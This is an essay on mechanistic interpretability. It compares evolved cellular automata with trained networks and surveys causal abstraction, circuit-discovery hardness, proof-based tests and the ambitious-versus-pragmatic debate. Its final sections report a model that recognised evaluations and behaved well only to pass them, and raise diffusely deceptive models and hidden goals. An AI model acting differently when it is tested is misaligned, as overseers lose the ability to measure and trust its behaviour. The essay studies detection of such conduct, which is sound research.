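Two groups published conflicting explanations of how trained networks combine rearrangements of five objects. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both had missed. They could not prove any useful minimum accuracy from the earlier explanations, but their own guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Even for a simple mathematical task, a convincing explanation supported by experiments can be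 too incomplete to account for how well the network performs.

### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not 0. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need.

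One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. In the small circuit that remained, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes double from single. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.

Another circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Adding text lowers this average, so Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit's connections that long inputs would cause errors.

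When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. But the sparse models needed much more compute to train and run for a given level of ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits also explain only selected tasks, whereas an AlgZoo explanation has to account for everything its network does, including its mistakes.

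### A pattern predicted in advance

Computational mechanics, which gave the Santa Fe group its definition of a domain, has also led to a successful prediction about transformers. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started by asking what anyone needs to remember about a sequence to predict the rest of it as well as possible.

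One example is a source that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the source started can narrow it down from the digits. After seeing 1101, the observer can be sure that a coin flip comes next. After seeing 10, the observer knows that the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has the same odds in both cases, but the digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and could be either in the second. A good predictor has to distinguish the two cases to get that later digit right.

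The observer's belief state is its set of probabilities for the possible positions in the cycle. With three possible hidden states, the probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues chose a source whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They calculated this pattern from the source alone, then trained a small transformer on the source's output. A linear projection of the transformer's activations showed the same fractal, which became clearer as training went on.

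This is strong evidence because the theory specified a complicated shape before anyone looked for it. The shape describes the state of the whole network, and nobody would find it by studying neurons separately. With another source, the predicted pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activations from several layers. But the researchers knew the hidden states because they had designed the sources, and nobody has a comparable description of the source of ordinary text.

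The original theory also covered only what the network represents, not how its weights produce it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) addressed the second question in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*. An ideal observer updates its beliefs after each digit, but an attention layer processes all the earlier digits at once. After adjusting the theory for this restriction, they could predict a different, intermediate pattern after the attention layer and how the layer would divide its attention. Their detailed account is for small transformers and a particular family of sources.

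### Learned cellular automata

Researchers have also trained cellular automata directly. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network takes the place of the rule table. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, give the basic update rule as:

new state = old state + f(neighbourhood)

Here f is the network, which is the same for every cell. A cell's state is usually a list of numbers. Some of these set its visible colour, and the others have no preset role. Training runs the automaton for many steps, compares the final picture with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. As in the Santa Fe experiments, the score depends only on the global result, and nobody specifies how the cells should achieve it.

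Such automata can grow a picture from a single cell and repair it after damage. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, looked for changes to the local rule that would have a simple effect on the whole picture. They used rank-one changes, in which every row of the table of adjustments is a multiple of the same row. One change stretched the finished picture horizontally and another vertically. Applying more or less of each change controlled the size, and the same changes worked on different pictures grown from a shared base rule.

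In these automata, a global property such as width corresponds to a direction in the rule's weights. Experimenters can use these directions to change the global pattern, but they found them by training and by comparing about 25,000 variants. The result doesn't explain how the cells coordinate their growth.

The closest modern counterparts to the evolved rule tables are the automata that Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google trained in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025). Each automaton's rule is a circuit of logic gates, such as AND and OR, acting on 0s and 1s. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of the 16 possible operations on two bits. Afterwards, it keeps only the operation with the most weight, so the final rule is an ordinary digital circuit with no approximate numbers.

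They first trained a circuit to reproduce the Game of Life. A cell and its eight neighbours have 2^9 = 512 possible states, so a computer can check every case and prove that the circuit is correct. The proof establishes what each cell will do next, but it adds nothing to what people already knew about the moving shapes in the Game of Life. A correct circuit is another way of writing Conway's rule, so every question about the long-term behaviour is as hard as before.

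They also trained an automaton to form a checkerboard from a random start. After they removed the unnecessary gates, only a handful remained. The pattern spread from the bottom left of the grid to the top right, although nothing in the training target favoured a direction. It also formed correctly on a larger grid than the one used in training. With so few gates, a person can trace which neighbours affect a cell and see where the direction comes from.

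Other circuits, which grow the outline of a lizard or a coloured letter, need many more gates. A reader can still understand each gate, calculate any cell's next state and find inputs that never matter. But the circuit diagram does not show which temporary patterns guide the growth, or whether the picture would recover from a given kind of damage. Checking every case is no longer practical, because if each cell holds eight bits, a neighbourhood of nine cells has 2^72 possible states, or about 5 × 10^21. To find out how the picture forms, researchers have to run the automaton and study its patterns, as Crutchfield and colleagues did.

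### Why some networks are easier to explain

A larger network can be easier to explain than a smaller one. The modular-addition transformer, which researchers have explained, has more than 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the AlgZoo model that the Alignment Research Center could not explain. But the transformer's task has a neat mathematical structure that researchers already knew, and its calculations split into a few circles that they could study one at a time. Belief states gave Shai and colleagues a similar advantage, and training limited how many parts of the sparse models could interact.

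Finding the second-largest number is easy to state as a task but has no comparable theory. The hand-built network scores 99 per cent and the trained one 95.3 per cent, so the trained network is probably not just using the hand-built method in another form. An explanation of its accuracy must also account for the less tidy calculations that make it wrong nearly 5 per cent of the time.

Some networks may have no short explanation. In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper trained a transformer to imitate a secret labelling rule and challenged others to recover it. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* recounts that he marked the challenge "solved" with an asterisk, because the winners made a strong case that recovering the rule from the network was not feasible, rather than writing the rule down.

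The standard of proof also affects which cases count as solved. Researchers usually accept an account of modular addition or a sparse circuit if it identifies the main calculation and experiments support it. By that standard, the five neurons explained in the 432-weight model would be a respectable partial success. The AlgZoo test also requires the explanation to account for the model's accuracy, and nobody has applied it to most of the other networks described here.

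The evolved majority-task rules would be a natural place to try it, and Wu and colleagues mention the average behaviour of cellular automata as a problem for future work. Passing would mean estimating the first particle rule's score of 0.775 from its 128 bits, without running the rule on any random starts, at least as accurately as sampling could with the same amount of computation.

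## How to test an explanation of a whole network

A higher-level description of a system has two parts: a translation, which turns any detailed state into a state in the new terms, and a rule that moves the new states forward in time. The description is faithful if two routes always lead to the same place. One route runs the system and then translates the result. The other translates the starting state and then applies the higher-level rule. With F for the system's own rule, T for the translation and G for the higher-level rule, the condition is:

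T(F(x)) = G(T(x)) for every state x

Israeli and Goldenfeld used this condition in their search for coarse rules. Rule 90 meets it exactly if F is two steps of the rule and T keeps only the even-numbered cells. Two steps set a cell to the exclusive-or of the cells two places away on each side. For an even-numbered cell, those are the nearest even-numbered cells, so G is rule 90 again. Here is a ring of ten cells:

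| | All ten cells | Even-numbered cells |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1100100110 | 10010 |
| After one step | 1111011110 | 11110 |
| After two steps | 1001010010 | 01100 |

Applying rule 90 once to the five-cell ring 10010 also gives 01100. The odd-numbered cells make no difference, so all 32 starts whose even-numbered cells read 10010 give this result. After a single step, however, the even-numbered cells depend only on the odd-numbered ones, so no rule could predict them from 10010. Whether a translation is faithful can therefore depend on the time scale.

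Faithfulness alone is a weak requirement, because a translation that gives every row the same label is trivially faithful but explains nothing. A description also has to preserve whatever people want explained.

The particle account of the majority-task rules meets the condition only approximately. Its translation doesn't apply until the row has condensed into domains and boundaries, and it ignores the exact cells inside each boundary. Under the first particle rule, for example, the γ leaves a clean white-to-black border about four steps late. On a ring of 73 white cells and 76 black ones, black wins if the particles are treated as points, because the γ arrives at step 73 and the μ at step 76. With the delay, the γ would arrive at step 77, and white would win. So the two routes can give different answers when the blocks are nearly equal in size.

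### Matching interventions as well as runs

In a cellular automaton, any row can be a starting row. Flipping a cell halfway through a run produces another such row, so a description that is faithful for every row already covers these experiments. In a neural network, however, ordinary inputs produce only some of the possible combinations of activations. A description can fit all the combinations that ordinary inputs produce and still be wrong about what causes what.

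Causal abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern defined and Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks, also requires that changing a variable in the higher-level algorithm have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formal definitions and the usual experiment, an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its activity with the activity that part had on a second input, and lets the run continue. Making the matching replacement in the algorithm should give the same output.

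A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the point. It takes two bits, a and b, and reports whether they differ. Neuron 1 computes a − b and neuron 2 computes b − a, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output is 1 if the two neurons add up to more than 0.5. Two explanations of the last step fit all four inputs:

- The output is 1 if at least one neuron is on.
- The output is 1 if exactly one neuron is on.

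No input turns both neurons on, so ordinary runs cannot show whether the network outputs 1 when at least one neuron is on or only when exactly one is. An interchange, which copies a neuron's value from one run into another, can distinguish the two explanations. With a = 1 and b = 0, neuron 1 is at 1 and neuron 2 is at 0. With a = 0 and b = 1, these values are swapped. Copying neuron 2's value from the second run into the first puts both neurons at 1. Their sum is 2, so the network outputs 1. This matches "at least one" and contradicts "exactly one", which predicts 0.

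Researchers usually report the share of interchanges in which the network and the algorithm agree. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and swapping neuron 2 exposes the wrong explanation in only one of them. That explanation would score 15 out of 16, or about 94 per cent, so a high average can conceal the one case that shows an explanation is wrong.

### Two explanations of one network

Suppose the network has two more hidden neurons. Neuron 3 computes a + b, and neuron 4 computes a + b − 1, again with 0 in place of any negative result. The score is neuron 1 plus neuron 2 plus neuron 3 minus twice neuron 4, and the output is 1 if the score is above 0.5.

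| a, b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Either pair of neurons, 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, gives the right answer on every input with the other pair switched off. A researcher who found the first pair would conclude that the network has one detector for each direction of difference, while one who found the second would conclude that it counts the 1s and cancels the count when there are two. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six reproduce the behaviour, but only these two pairs need all their neurons to do so.

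Disabling one neuron at a time gives yet another impression. Only disabling neuron 4 causes errors, because neuron 3 then raises the score for 1, 1 to 2. But the network still works if neurons 3 and 4 are both disabled.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that the problem also affects causal abstraction, because many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. The problem arises whether researchers first isolate a circuit and then work out what it does, or first propose an algorithm and then look for a part of the network that fits it.

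Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. This comparison helps when one explanation fills in the details of another, but not when two explanations predict different results from the same experiment. For example, if the pair of directional detectors were the whole method, switching off neurons 1 and 2 would break the network, and it doesn't.

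Combined interventions have settled a similar question in neuroscience. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a mouse brain region that is active on both sides while the animal waits to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the wait ended. Together, the results indicated that either side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have established alone.

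### When the translation does all the work

One perfectly faithful description of the first particle rule uses no particles. It labels each row with the colour that will eventually fill it, and its higher-level rule is "keep the label". Running the automaton for a step never changes the eventual colour, so the two routes always agree. But calculating the label requires running the automaton to the end, so the translation does the whole computation.

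Sutter and colleagues proved that something similar can happen with almost any network. Features are often spread over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues' method first re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, then swaps the values of some of those coordinates between runs. Their method allowed only linear changes of coordinates, such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction, and Sutter and colleagues' proof allows any reversible change.

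Their theorem has five conditions. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. For each possible output, every layer has some activations that lead to it. The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order. The network performs the task correctly. Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that copy values from other runs. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can compute what the algorithm would do and map the result to activations that produce the same output.

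The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In one task, a small network received four groups of four numbers and had to report whether the statements "the first two groups match" and "the last two groups match" were both true or both false. Linear translations aligned the trained network with the expected algorithm well in early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear translations removed this difference, which also removed the apparent evidence about where the network held the information. The most complex translation reached over 80 per cent agreement even on untrained networks with random weights.

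The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the name based on the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet Sutter and colleagues found non-linear translations with perfect agreement for untrained models of every size. An untrained model cannot be using the algorithm, so the translation must have supplied the algorithm.

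However, one deliberately odd algorithm, which copies the first group of numbers and does everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50 per cent under every kind of translation tried. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their translations. Simpler translations also worked better as training went on, and linear ones came close to perfect agreement only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. Much of the evidence therefore depends on how simple the translation is, but there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Earlier researchers who trained small classifiers to read information out of activations faced the same problem and never resolved it.

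The particle account is fairly safe from this criticism because its filter reads each row once, with a small, fixed memory, and has no access to the final answer.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

A correct explanation may be impractical to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed this problem for multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of neuron layers. They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on a particular input. No algorithm can therefore decide this in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Deciding whether the network contains such a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

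Small circuits are not necessarily easy to find, although some hard problems do become manageable when one quantity is small. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, contrasts two problems about networks of points joined by lines. The first is to choose k points so that every line touches at least one of them. An algorithm can take any uncovered line and try each of its two ends, which for k = 10 creates at most 2^10 = 1,024 branches. The second is to find k points that are all joined to one another. The obvious method checks every set of k points, and a network of 1,000 points has about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten.

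Problems like the first are called fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small sufficient circuit is at least as hard as the second kind, even if the network has few layers, inputs and outputs. They obtained similar results for finding small sets of neurons whose removal changes the output, and for finding small sets whose activity on one input, when copied into runs on other inputs, makes the network produce the first input's output. Standard kinds of approximation don't help with these problems either.

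In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about whether a logical formula can be true, requires exponential time. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that the hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], the assumption behind the small-circuit results, and that FPT ≠ W[1] implies P ≠ NP. Both weaker claims remain open, but the refutation removes one reason for believing FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter still uses that assumption to rebuild results that used to depend on the hypothesis.

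The new algorithm is also unlikely to help anyone find circuits. Some circuit problems can be translated into logical formulas, but Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) warns that for many problems the translation adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

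Finding a less strictly defined circuit is easy. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. You can find one by removing neurons in turn until the behaviour fails, then putting the last one back. In the four-neuron network above, removing neurons 1, 2 and then 3 gives the circuit of neurons 3 and 4, which breaks without neuron 3. Starting with neuron 4 breaks the behaviour at once, so the circuit is the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why popular methods that remove components one at a time sometimes give useful circuits but often include unnecessary parts, or give different answers when the settings change.

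All these hardness results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, as the sparse models in the previous section did by design. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far are evidence against it.

### A microprocessor with every transistor known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' methods on a system that people already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They knew every connection and could record every transistor at every moment.

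They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were essential to one game but unnecessary for the other two. A researcher who saw the same result in an animal's cells might have concluded that those cells were specialised for one behaviour. But none of the chip's transistors is specialised for Donkey Kong or either of the other games. They form general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add binary digits, and disabling a transistor stops only one game when that game needs an operation the others don't use.

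Recording was also misleading, because the activity of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although their function had nothing to do with brightness. Searching for patterns shared across the whole chip revealed some real signals, including the clock that synchronises its parts. But none of the methods recovered the organisation an engineer would describe, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and memory registers, and these carry out a program's instructions.

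The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Jonas and Kording acknowledged. Brains are noisy, work on many things in parallel and can adapt to damage. Hu and colleagues mention that temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the bird recovers from permanent damage to the same region. Whole video games are also a poor choice of behaviour to study, because each uses many operations at once. An experimenter who could write short test programs, such as one that only adds and another that only copies, would have learned much more. Neuroscientists also normally combine methods and revise their hypotheses instead of applying each technique once.

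Trained networks also differ from the chip in that their weights contain everything they have learned. A game's program sits in memory outside the processor, so studying the processor alone could not explain the game. Researchers can record and disable any part of a network, as Jonas and Kording could with the chip. Networks can also compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that after an attention head is disabled, later parts of the network make up for some of the loss, to an extent that varies with the input.

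The study is useful as a check on methods. Complete access, striking correlations and large effects from damage were all available, but together they did not lead to the known answer. The study doesn't establish that a chip or a network is beyond experimental understanding.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

One way to test an explanation of a network is to see whether it helps prove how well the network performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They then tried to prove that each network's accuracy was at least a certain figure.

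The networks used a simple method in which a single attention head attended more to larger numbers and copied what it attended to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplied its share of attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 30, 32, 29, 25, the 32 therefore gets about 90 per cent of the attention.

One can write a proof without using the explanation, by running the network on all 64^4 (about 17 million) sequences. Gross and colleagues used the explanation to avoid most of that work. Because attention takes weighted averages, they could show that a network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs used more of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the sequence.

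| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| The same, without one method for combining parts | 34.9% | 2^21 |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less computation than the second but guarantees far lower accuracy. The networks themselves are just as accurate as before, but the guarantee falls because the proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out.

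The last row of the table shows how much depends on knowing how parts vary together. Suppose one part of a network subtracts 10 from a score on certain inputs, and another part adds 10 on the same inputs. The total never changes, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately has to allow for a drop of 10. Gross and colleagues' method for combining parts avoids some of this loss.

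They also found that when a simplification described a particular network more accurately, a proof of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy. Proof length and guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used together to measure understanding without relying on whether a person finds the explanation convincing.

The measure is strict, perhaps too strict for large networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's weight tables at once, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. The Alignment Research Center's accuracy estimates only have to be close on average, so they can be made without assuming the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing their own requirement in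 a similar way. They also admit that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from their proofs, which measured an understanding they already had.

### Criteria for a good explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that the field needs standard ways to evaluate its claims and propose a framework with five dimensions. The tests described above suggest the following criteria for an explanation of a whole network:

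1. It specifies the behaviour and the inputs it covers. A circuit that matches the network on a set of test prompts may fail on others, and checking all inputs is a much harder problem.
2. Its translation is simple, and researchers choose what kinds of translation to allow before they see the results. The same procedure should fail on an untrained network. If it succeeds there, the translation is probably doing the work.
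3. It correctly predicts the effects of interventions, including combinations of activity that ordinary inputs never produce. Researchers should report the failures individually as well as the average, since a wrong explanation can fail in only one case out of 16.
4. It does better than specific rivals in experiments where their predictions differ. Disabling several parts together is especially useful when a network may have more than one way of doing the task.
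5. It predicts how well the network performs, including its mistakes, with less computation than running the network on every input. Whatever it leaves out should count against it, as it does in a proof.

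## The argument from cellular automata to interpretability

The evolved automata suggest an argument against some of the hopes people have for interpretability:

1. A complete account of an evolved automaton's parts does not supply its strategy.
2. Trained networks resemble evolved automata in the ways that matter, because they have many simple parts and a search selected them only for their results.
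3. Some of the claims people make for interpretability rest on understanding each part of a network.
4. Those claims therefore do not follow from the evidence that people give for them.

The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no account of the parts can establish how the whole behaves. The weak version is that an account of the parts may be enough, but researchers have to show that it is. If the strong version were right, much interpretability research would be wasted effort, while the weak version only gives researchers more to do.

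### Two uses of complex systems

In 1998, Melanie Mitchell used the evolved automata in a related way, in a dispute about how to explain thinking. Some cognitive scientists treated thought as computation on symbols, while others treated it as a dynamical system in which brain, body and surroundings change together continuously. Some of the second group wanted to drop all talk of symbols and representations. Mitchell argued in *A Complex-Systems Perspective on the “Computation vs. Dynamics” Debate in Cognitive Science* that a full explanation needs both approaches.

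Mitchell considered a purely dynamical account of a majority-task rule, which would treat each configuration as a point in a 149-dimensional space and each run as a path through that space. It could identify the end points of the paths, all 0s and all 1s, and work out how stable they are. But the end points are just the two possible answers, and the computation that selects one happens along the path. The account would also miss the blocks and borders inside each configuration. Mitchell regarded particles as representations because they compress information about the starting row and carry it elsewhere, although they are "nowhere explicitly encoded" in the rule.

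She expected the same to be true of cognition, but she offered the automata as an "intuition pump" (Dennett's term for an example that makes a hard idea easier to think about), not as a model of a mind. Her conclusion was more favourable to interpretability than the argument above, because she wanted researchers to look inside a system for the structures that carry its information. This is roughly what people who search for features and circuits do.

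Hendrycks and Hiscott drew a more hostile conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe AI models as complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and many weak connections, and doubt that such systems can be reduced to simple mechanisms. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule. For AI models, Hendrycks and Hiscott would start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers find the pattern that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.

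Part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case is about size. They doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, they reason, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Among the evolved automata, the first particle rule's table fits into 32 characters, but the particle catalogue that helps explain it is longer. A tiny system can therefore still need explaining, and a helpful explanation need not be shorter than the system. Size is a good reason to doubt any short summary of everything a model does, but it does not rule out a short account of one behaviour.

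Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. Any summary leaves out exceptions, and the danger often lies in those exceptions. The particle account has this weakness too, since it leaves out the disorderly early steps in which many of the rule's errors begin.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite interpretability's disappointing record. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that the highlights hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one task, and the components they found did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. These are real failures of particular methods, but they do not establish that the parts of a network cannot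 explain its behaviour.

### What premise 1 establishes

The first premise is true if "an account of the parts" means a list that describes each of the 128 outputs separately, but false if the account includes everything the entries do together.

Most people who find the premise convincing probably mean something in between, which is what a capable person could learn from the table with reasonable effort. Schemata make some rules much easier to read, which weakens that version of the premise.

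The premise does establish that there is a gap between knowing the local rules and understanding the global behaviour. Eight entries of the first particle rule explain why the border β stands still, but the table doesn't show that those eight belong together.

The premise also comes from a small set of examples. One good example refutes the claim that understanding each part always brings an understanding of the whole, but it cannot show that understanding the parts never does. In the small network that adds up all 149 cells, for example, the weights are enough to explain the whole network.

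### Automata and transformers

The second premise faces more serious objections. Information in the evolved automata moves at most three cells per step, so something has to carry it across the row, and particles do this. In a transformer, an attention head can copy information from the first token of a text to the thousandth in a single layer. A transformer therefore does not need travelling patterns, and the discovery of particles in automata is little reason to expect them in transformers.

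The automata also apply the same rule table at every step, for up to 298 steps in the majority task, so a small flaw can grow. For example, a border that drifted by a third of a cell per step made the size contests unfair. A transformer has far fewer layers (18 in the research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied), each with its own weights. A researcher can therefore study one layer's weights knowing that they act at only one stage of the computation, whereas every entry in a rule table can act at every step.

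These differences shrink when a model generates text. It produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again with the same weights, so the whole network acts as the repeated rule. An 18-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens goes through 18,000 layers in sequence, and the later ones depend on tokens produced by the earlier ones. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind lists this process, along with long conversations and the use of software tools, among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still seems far off.

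The loop is easier to study than a row of cells because people can read the text that passes from one round to the next. This helps only as far as the text reflects what is driving the model. Even then, an explanation of how the model chose one token may leave out why a thousand tokens produced the result they did, just as a correct account of one step of an automaton leaves out the contest between blocks.

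The claim about selection holds up better. Ordinary language model training doesn't reward a weight or neuron for being easy to understand, any more than the genetic algorithm did. Training is far less wasteful than the genetic algorithm's random changes, though, because it compares the model's prediction with the real text at every token and calculates how each weight should change.

The resemblance is therefore too loose for detailed lessons about one system to apply to the other. The weak version of the argument does not need it, because networks provide their own examples. In the four-neuron network in the previous section, either of two pairs of neurons can perform the whole task, a fact missing from descriptions of the single neurons. The 432-weight AlgZoo model has no hidden parts, and its makers still could not fully explain it. Given such examples, the automata serve mainly as an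 illustration.

### Who relies on each part?

Interpretability researchers can fairly object to the third premise on the grounds that they do not study parts in isolation. A circuit describes several components working together, and a feature can spread across many neurons. Williams and colleagues reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge of reductionism for a related reason. They treat no level of description as more real than the others, so in their view researchers can look for mechanisms without having to start from the smallest pieces.

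Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred method also works with patterns across many neurons, so it is closer to research on features than the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" suggest. They argue that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than any part alone. But redundancy would have the same effect. The four-neuron network still works when either pair is removed, even though each pair has a clear function.

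The premise is much stronger when applied to claims that something is absent. The clearest case is enumerative safety, the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking that none plays a dangerous role. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* raises the possibility that deception is so diffuse that no part of a deceptive model is itself deceptive.

The majority-task rules have a diffuse ability of this kind. They compare the sizes of regions far wider than any neighbourhood, yet no single cell or table entry does so. An inspector who searched all 128 entries for one that compared sizes would find none and might wrongly conclude that the rule lacked the ability, even though the list was complete and correct. An inspector with the particle catalogue would find the comparison in the collisions. A claim that an ability is absent therefore requires a complete list of the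 right kind of thing, in this case particle collisions rather than table entries.

Gao (2025) gives the most direct defence of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, compares less demanding methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each experiment yields a little information and may suggest the wrong explanation. A deeper understanding would be like using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects deeper understanding to be more useful for future models that differ from today's, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

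Gao doesn't take a plausible label as evidence of understanding. In one test he favours, researchers replace each feature's real activity with the activity predicted by a written explanation of when it is active, then check whether the model performs as well as before. In another, they disable everything outside a proposed circuit. According to Gao, every method currently scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. He therefore accepts the weak version's requirement and reports that nobody has yet met it.

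A commenter on Gao's essay argued that to be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that makes the answer wrong. That requires knowing the whole model in detail, which the commenter doubted any person could do. Another commenter asked whether researchers might end up with many explanations, each valid for a small range of inputs, and none valid for all of them. Attribution graphs are already somewhat like this, because each covers only one prompt. Even when an explanation passes every test, other explanations may fit equally well.

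### Finding one dangerous pattern

Another objection is that the conclusion doesn't matter much, even if all three premises are true. People who want to catch a particular kind of bad behaviour may not need to know how the rest of the model works.

Nanda's team makes this case in what it calls a pragmatic vision for interpretability. The team's main example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

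The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. The team concluded that "Partial understanding sufficed". It was enough to show that the figure of 0 per cent was misleading, but not that 8 per cent was right, since the subtraction only partly suppressed the awareness and could have had other effects. The team describes telling such side effects apart from the intended one as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

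The generation-13 majority rule is a simple case where a detector works without any wider understanding. A program that looked only for the two borders that expand white blocks could predict an all-white row whenever it found either border, with no information about checkerboards or size contests.

If the program found neither border, however, there would be no grounds for an answer, because the row could still end up white by winning its contests. Finding a pattern that is known to cause an outcome is good evidence that the outcome will follow, but failing to find it is weak evidence of safety unless nothing else can cause the outcome. The pragmatic approach therefore escapes the argument when it is used to detect a problem, but using it to conclude that a system is safe raises the same question as the ambitious approach does.

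Barez and colleagues treat the two approaches as separate research orientations without ranking them. They say supporters of the ambitious approach want full understanding because it could rule out hidden failures. Researchers taking the pragmatic approach can partly address this concern with tests whose answer is known. In one, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to find it. Success is evidence that a method can find hidden goals, though goals that arise on their own may be harder to find than ones researchers put there.

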